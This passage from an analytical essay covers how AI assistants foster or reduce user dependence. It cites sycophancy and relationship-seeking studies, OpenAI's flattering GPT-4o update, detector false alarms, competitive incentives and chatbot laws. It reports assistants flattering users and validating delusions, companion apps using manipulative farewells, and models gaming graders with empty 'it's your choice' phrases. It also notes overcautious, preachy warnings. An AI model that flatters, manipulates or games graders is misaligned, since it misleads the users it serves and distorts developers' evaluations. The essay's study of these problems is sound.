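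Another problem with effective empowerment is that it falls as a person's preferences become settled. If Ana picks pottery nine times out of ten, she scores only 0.47 bits. If she always picks it, she scores 0, although she could also choose choir. Under the 2005 definition she would still score 1 bit. Training an AI to increase effective empowerment would therefore reward it for unsettling people who have made up their minds.

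*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a training method for coding assistants. The assistant learns to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The method needs no human ratings. A language model estimates how likely each next token of an existing program is, and the training data keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40, the running product is 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.36, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

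A simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems with one of the trained assistants as with the best alternative. Eighteen people then wrote code with this assistant and with an untrained one limited to short suggestions, for 15 minutes each. Fourteen preferred the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The study is small and covers only puzzle-like programming tasks, but it is one of the few that tested an assistant trained on such an objective with real users.

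Ellis and colleagues expect the method to work for other writing too. In Ana's letter to her sister, however, the predictable words may be the ones that matter. Any language model can finish "I'm sorry I haven't", which would save Ana a few seconds, but she most needs to write that sentence herself.

### Seeming to support autonomy

An assistant can be graded as supporting the user's autonomy just for adding "but it's your choice" to whatever it was going to say. Sharma and colleagues found that their grader sometimes passed one reply and failed another that gave identical advice, only because the first added a phrase like "but you know best". Training on that grader would teach the assistant to add the phrase to every message.

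A better test has a simulated user choose the option the assistant argued against. If Ana decides to complain in writing after the assistant recommended a meeting, an assistant that respects her choice will help her write a good letter. One that only says the choice is hers may write a weak letter or keep bringing up the meeting. The grader should compare how well the assistant helps with each option and ignore its disclaimers.

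Flattery sways users more than graders. A user who is told all day that her instincts are excellent will probably report that the assistant understands her and has confidence in her, two of the things the health care questionnaire measures. *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (Compton and Nagendran, 2026) argues, without offering data, that feedback should vary with what the person does, so that an assistant can be warm and still tell a good apology from a poor one. A developer could check for this by submitting both kinds of apology in the same friendly tone. If the praise hardly changes, a high autonomy rating from users is weak evidence that the assistant supports their autonomy.

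Some users want to be told what to do. HumanAgencyBench rewards models for leaving major decisions to the user, even when the user gives a reason for handing them over, such as stress. Models typically hesitated and then recommended something anyway. After a single message about a choice like leaving a marriage, caution is right. But someone who has thought about two job offers for a month and asks which one the assistant would take is exercising autonomy by asking for an opinion, and refusing to give one leaves them to decide without help. The assistant can answer, give its reasons, and say what fact would change its recommendation.

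Anderson and colleagues would let users choose among three roles: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. They argue that today's assistants treat supporting autonomy as obeying the user, when it also includes disagreeing and letting the user overrule them. The role should also change with the situation. Someone who chose the concierge for help with emails may not want it to write every message in a failing relationship. Safety comes first when a person is in immediate danger, as Sharma and colleagues also say.

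### Who decides what a person would endorse

Claude's constitution permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and supporting autonomy depends on the same test. The test is hard to apply because the system may have partly shaped the user's current opinion, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually treat people's goals as fixed in advance and independent of the system. They call for socioaffective alignment, which means aligning an AI system with a person's goals while taking into account how the system and the person influence each other. The dilemmas they consider include how to weigh immediate against long-term well-being, and how to protect a person's autonomy in a relationship that changes her.

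The Claude conversations provide real examples of this. Most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still expressed those beliefs rather than regret, so a survey would probably count the worst cases as successes.

Letting the developer decide for users risks paternalism, and a company that profits from use is a poor judge. To address the paternalism, Anderson and colleagues make their well-being mode optional and reversible, and the assistant gives a short explanation whenever it pushes back. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and they call for audits of both.

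The most practical course is to help the user make an informed decision. The separate survey that other objectives need could also show Ana some facts, such as the hours she spent with the assistant in March and in September, and then ask for her reasons. She might still endorse an arrangement that is bad for her, but her answer would rest on accurate information. This will not work for delusions, so developers need a separate rule against confirming false beliefs, whatever users say about them.

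### Ana's evenings and Ben's company

Ana tells the assistant that she wants company in the evenings until she knows more people. Since she has her own reason for wanting this, the assistant can keep her company without hinting that she should be elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time. After three months, the assistant could remind Ana of what she said and ask whether it is still true. If she says that she now prefers the evenings as they are, the assistant should believe her, correct any mistaken beliefs she has about her sister's silence, and continue to keep her company. Training should give the assistant the same reward whichever answer she gives, because otherwise it will learn to steer her toward the answer with the higher reward.

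This objective suits Ben better than most of the others. His reliance counts against the assistant only if he feels trapped in it or would reject it on reflection. A grader using HumanAgencyBench's rules might still mark the assistant down for agreeing to be his companion, so a developer would need to waive the rule against this for adults who ask for a companion and understand what they are getting.

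If the assistant tells Ben about a telephone befriending service and he never rings it, his empowerment still rises under Klyubin's version, because he has another option. It doesn't rise under the effective version, which also gives almost no credit for evenings that always go the same way. Klyubin's version is closer to what Ben would want, since he has the number if he ever needs it and can still ask the assistant to pick tonight's film.

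## What users and companies stand to lose

Supporting Ben's autonomy lets him keep his conversations, but most of the other objectives would take something away from users or companies. An assistant trained against dependence may be less useful, and people may like it less even if it helps them just as much. Some may leave for a competitor, which costs the company money and may not benefit those users. A company sees ratings and departures within weeks, long before it could see any fall in dependence, so they strongly influence which model it releases.

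### Whether the assistant helps less

The best evidence on usefulness comes from an experiment that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. A steering vector is a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in one direction. Adding it made the model joke, talk about its feelings, claim experiences of its own and show interest in getting closer to the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

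The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, from very cold to very warm. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK policy, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored only 0.22 points higher on helpfulness than the cold ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the gap did not change over the month. The ratings measure how helpful the chatbot felt, and short chats about personal troubles or politics are a poor test of coding ability. But they suggest that a developer can train an assistant to stop trying to win users' affection without making them feel less helped.

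Objectives that train an assistant to hold back help, by contrast, can make it less useful. Someone who just wanted the answer to a sum would find a tutor trained to give hints, like the one by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, worse than it was before that training. How much usefulness is lost therefore depends mostly on whether the assistant can tell who wants to learn.

A company can also make its assistant less pleasant without reducing dependence. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, struck many users as colder than earlier models. According to *ChatGPT-5 hasn't fully fixed its most concerning problem* (2025), an opinion column in The Star, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and other researchers at Hugging Face found that when users shared vulnerabilities, GPT-5 recommended talking to a human half as often as OpenAI's earlier model o3.

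### Ratings after one conversation

Some of what people like in a chatbot is bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum that had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

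People who had talked to the approving chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. When asked to write to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read approving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

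The comparison exaggerates what a company would lose by giving honest replies. In the third experiment of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the less popular chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. A chatbot that weighed both sides would probably have lost less than 13%. The experiment had no neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as mild approval. The outcomes are also intentions that people stated straight after one conversation. The title uses "dependence" to mean trust in the chatbot and an intention to return, which is closer to reliance in the sense used here.

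Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies in one of the imagined disputes. A warm, human-like style made no reliable difference to how people rated the replies or whether they would come back. So a developer who trains an assistant to stop taking the user's side can't count on a friendlier tone to win back the lost ratings. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude users gave higher than average approval to conversations that could disempower them.

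### Ratings after a month

One-off ratings overstate how much users will miss a warm chatbot. In the first session of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because participants had tired slightly of the warm versions and grown slightly fonder of the cold ones. A company that compared its models on first impressions would overestimate the loss in engagement from choosing a colder one almost threefold.

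The version with half the maximum dose of relationship-seeking (0.5) scored highest, and the warmest version put some people off. The study also placed 100 models from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, which the study describes as close to 0.5, the dose that people found most engaging and became most attached to.

People grew more attached to the warm versions even as they found them less appealing. Those who had talked to a warm version reported about 6 points more sadness when the conversations ended each week, and this difference widened over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person ended up wanting the chatbot more while liking it less.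 Among people who also talked about personal matters, the estimate was one in 11.

After four weeks, the warm versions had produced no measurable benefit for participants' emotional or social health. They lifted people's mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over time. On this evidence, users of a less clingy assistant lose little besides some enjoyment, part of which fades anyway.

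The trial is an imperfect guide to the market because participants used the version the researchers gave them, and 89% completed the study. Outside a trial, someone who finds an assistant dull on the first day can normally switch to another and never reach the twentieth session.

### ChatGPT from April 2025 to February 2026

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest account of how a company weighs these costs. The New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, known internally as HH, over staff objections because trial users preferred it and returned more often.

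OpenAI withdrew HH within days because its most vocal users complained. The trials had measured how people used a flattering model over a short period, but not how they would feel once they noticed the flattery. But OpenAI replaced HH with the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered "too sycophant-y". The company did not want to lose that version's gains in science and coding, so flattery remained in the default model until August.

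GPT-5, which then replaced GPT-4o, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts told the reporters that it was safer. Four employees said that in October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and wrote to all staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is good evidence that managers saw safety and growth as competing, but the reporters do not say how much more often people returned to HH, or how many had left GPT-5. OpenAI was also facing stronger competitors, so some of those users might have left anyway.

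When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, a small group of users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. In January, OpenAI (2026) explained that these users had wanted more time to move their work and had liked the model's "conversational style and warmth". It also announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

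Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. If that is a share of all users, it understates the model's appeal, because only subscribers had been able to choose it since August. Some people objected to the newer models' guardrails, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. Others set up their own copies through OpenAI's developer service, where the model was still available. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing the support system they relied on.

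The protests reveal little about what the average user thought, but they show that a few strongly attached customers can change what a company sells. OpenAI says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer a choice of tones and controls for warmth. But OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

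### Warnings for people who don't need them

An assistant that watches for signs of dependence will sometimes see them where there are none. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, or 150 in every 100,000. A detector that caught 95% of them and correctly cleared 95% of everyone else would flag about 140 users who show heightened attachment and about 5,000 who don't.

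| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 143 | 4,992 | 5,135 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 94,858 | 94,865 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 143 of the 5,135 flagged users, or 2.8%, are true cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. Among that many people, the detector would wrongly flag about 40 million.

Existing detectors are probably worse than this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used a language model to label troubling behaviour in the conversations of 19 people who had been harmed. The model's agreement with human labellers was moderate, at 0.566. The humans agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613, so a developer can't solve the problem just by copying human judgement more closely.

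A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people. For labels concerning harm, the same researchers accepted only matches the model scored at least 9 out of 10, instead of the usual 7. If a stricter detector cleared 99.9% of unaffected users but caught only 60% of those affected, it would flag 190 people per 100,000, 90 of them correctly, and miss 60 affected users. A developer can also run the detector only in groups where the problem is common. In a group where 5% are affected, half of the original detector's flags would be correct.

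The effect on the 4,992 depends on what the assistant does when the detector flags them. If Ana asks how to get her deposit back and the assistant replies that she may be relying on it too much, she learns that it is watching her and has misunderstood. She may stop mentioning anything personal. Anderson and colleagues point to older psychological research showing that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. OpenAI evidently heard similar complaints, since its January announcement promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses".

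The false alarms matter less if the assistant's response would suit anyone. Asking Ana how her sister is does her no harm if the detector was wrong. Refusing to continue, showing a warning label or switching to a colder tone would harm her, and a detector whose alarms are false 97 times out of 100 can't justify any of these.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI avoid the problem of detection, because everyone gets them. They rest on the idea that people become attached because they forget this, and the evidence for that is poor. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people identical replies but told half that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had. People trusted the reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but an approving reply made them just as sure that they were right, and just as unwilling to apologize,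 whichever source they were told.

The experiment tested a label on one written reply rather than a notice that interrupts a long conversation, and it measured the effect of flattery, not attachment. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to measuring attachment. Most participants continued to believe that AI is not conscious, and on average they still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, yet they grew sadder about parting from it. But the warm versions shifted people's beliefs towards AI being conscious by about 5 points out of 100, which a reminder might counteract.

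In 2026 Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that compulsory reminders could harm people who are already isolated, by stressing that their confidant is not a person. They based this on related research, not on a trial of the reminders. Still, the argument fits Ben's case, because he knows he is talking to a machine, and a notice saying so every evening would mostly remind him that nobody else is there.

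### The company that goes first

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users. At each company, 900 light users spend two hours a week with the assistant and 100 heavy users spend 20, for a total of 3,800 hours a week. The first company trains its assistant against dependence. The light users don't notice. Of the heavy users, 60 stay and cut back to 15 hours, and 40 move to the second company and still spend 20.

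| | First company: users | First company: hours | Second company: users | Second company: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trains against dependence | 1,000 | 3,800 | 1,000 | 3,800 |
| Only the first does | 960 | 2,700 | 1,040 | 4,600 |
| Both do | 1,000 | 3,300 | 1,000 | 3,300 |

The first company loses 4% of its users but 29% of its hours, and its competitor's hours rise by 21%. The 40 people who left are no better off. If both companies change their training and users have no other company to switch to, each company loses 13% of its hours, and all 200 heavy users cut back rather than 60. A company acting alone therefore loses more hours and gets fewer heavy users to cut back.

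The numbers are invented, and the public evidence on lost customers is thin, consisting mostly of executives' statements such as Turley's message. The experiment on the Chai app suggests that a companion app could lose a great deal if it stopped rewarding replies that keep people talking. A general assistant that people also use for work probably has less to lose, though its users can switch easily, since many people already use more than one chatbot.

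### When restraint pays

The first company's loss depends on how it earns money. If it sells advertising, its income depends on hours of use and falls by about 29%. If everyone pays the same monthly fee, its income falls by 4%, and it saves the cost of running the assistant for the lost hours. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to keep people talking.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that people who get real help will want to subscribe. But it also says that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later, OpenAI's Code Orange memo set a target for daily users.

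Subscriptions also give attached users more influence if those users are more likely to pay. Suppose half of the heavy users in the example subscribe, but only one in 20 light users does. The first company then has 95 subscribers. If 20 of the 40 users who leave were subscribers, it loses 21% of its income. In August 2025, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying customers.

Companies could also gain trust through restraint, if users come to prefer an assistant that tells them the truth. Kirk and colleagues found that people came to like the colder versions more over time, and the withdrawal of HH shows that obvious flattery can backfire in days. But Cheng and colleagues found that flattery people didn't notice increased their trust in both the chatbot's competence and its integrity, and participants often described the chatbot as objective or honest. A company loses trust only for what its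 users can detect. On companion apps, for example, manipulative farewells put people off when the pressure was crude but not when it was only hinted at.

Lawsuits are a stronger incentive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before he took his own life. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations and introduced alerts for parents. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies.

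Liability works best when there is a death or a hospital admission, and a transcript that links it to the chatbot. A user who slowly loses touch with her sister has no injury that a court would recognize, and nothing in the transcript shows the cause. Lawsuits will push companies to improve crisis responses but do much less about ordinary dependence. They may even lead companies to have their chatbots defensively give a phone number and end the conversation.

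### Laws for every provider

A law that binds all providers removes the advantage a company gains by holding back. The first laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate what the user sees. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to clearly disclose that a chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might think it is, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar crisis protocol, and operators must tell users of all ages that the chatbot is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

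Ana spends about 50 minutes an evening with the assistant, so she would never see the three-hour reminder. Neither law limits what a company may reward in training. An early version of SB 243 came closer by barring features that encourage excessive use, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, similarly targets manipulative techniques for prolonging an emotional relationship with a minor, such as feigning distress when a child wants to leave.

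China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, directly target dependence. The December 2025 draft from the country's internet regulator barred providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required them to issue reminders after two hours of continuous use and to let users leave easily. Of these laws, the ban on such design goals comes closest to regulating the training reward. It is hard to enforce because a model trained on ordinary approval ratings can learn to encourage dependence without anyone intending it. The draft also required providers to recognize users who were becoming dependent, but this detection would produce false alarms, as any other detector does.

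All such laws have to say which products they cover. In the survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, a third of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% an app designed for companionship. A law limited to companion apps would therefore miss most of this use, while one that included general assistants would also show notices to people working on spreadsheets. The most attached users will also go to some trouble to get around a restriction, as those who built their own copies of GPT-4o did.

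Cheng and colleagues don't expect market forces alone to reduce sycophancy, and they call on regulators to require behavioural audits before release. An audit would address companies' incentives more directly than a notice, provided that it measures effects on users as well as what the model says. Otherwise every provider will learn to pass a test of single replies.

### A mode that people choose

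Anderson and colleagues would leave the default assistant unchanged and add an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. This avoids part of the competitive problem, since users have little reason to leave a company over a feature they can ignore. The mode would look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance or a habit of bringing every ordinary decision to the assistant. It might first slow the conversation down and name the pattern, then ask whether the user wants a different kind of help, and suggest outside support only if the problem continued. Providers would state what each mode optimizes for and repeat their tests after every major update.

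They also answer the objection that a company could do this with settings and reminders, without changing the training. They argue that if the underlying model still learns to win approval, every later round of training will work against the added features. This seems right, but it also counts against their own proposal if the company trains the default mode on approval and the well-being mode shares most of that training.

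The main limit is that the users who most need the mode may not switch it on. Someone who already worries about her evenings with the assistant might, but someone whose chatbot has convinced him that his friends are jealous probably won't. If 10% of all users chose the mode, for example, it might still reach only 5% of dependent users. People's choices also depend on which chatbot they have been using. In the month-long trial, the warm versions moved people's view of the chatbot about 14 points from tool towards friend and made them want more such companionship. A company that offers the choice after users have spent a year with a clinging default will get different answers from one that offers it on the first day.

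### The charge of paternalism

Critics object that a company shouldn't decide how much companionship an adult gets from a chatbot. Many of the people who protested over GPT-4o said something similar, and OpenAI has since adopted the principle of "treating adults like adults". The objection is persuasive against warnings, refusals and deliberate coldness. These measures override what a person has asked for, based on a detector that is usually wrong, and they annoy or hurt some people who have thought carefully about what they want.

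The objection is much weaker against changing the reward. A developer who stops rewarding return visits takes away nothing that users asked for. If recent models are close to the level of warmth that people become most attached to, companies are already influencing how attached their users become, whether or not they mean to, so the default isn't neutral either. Making the well-being mode optional, as Anderson and colleagues propose, answers much of the rest of the objection.

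Under this approach, Ben could have a warm assistant if he asked for one. He would lose only the remarks that training had added to make him stay longer, though he might miss them.
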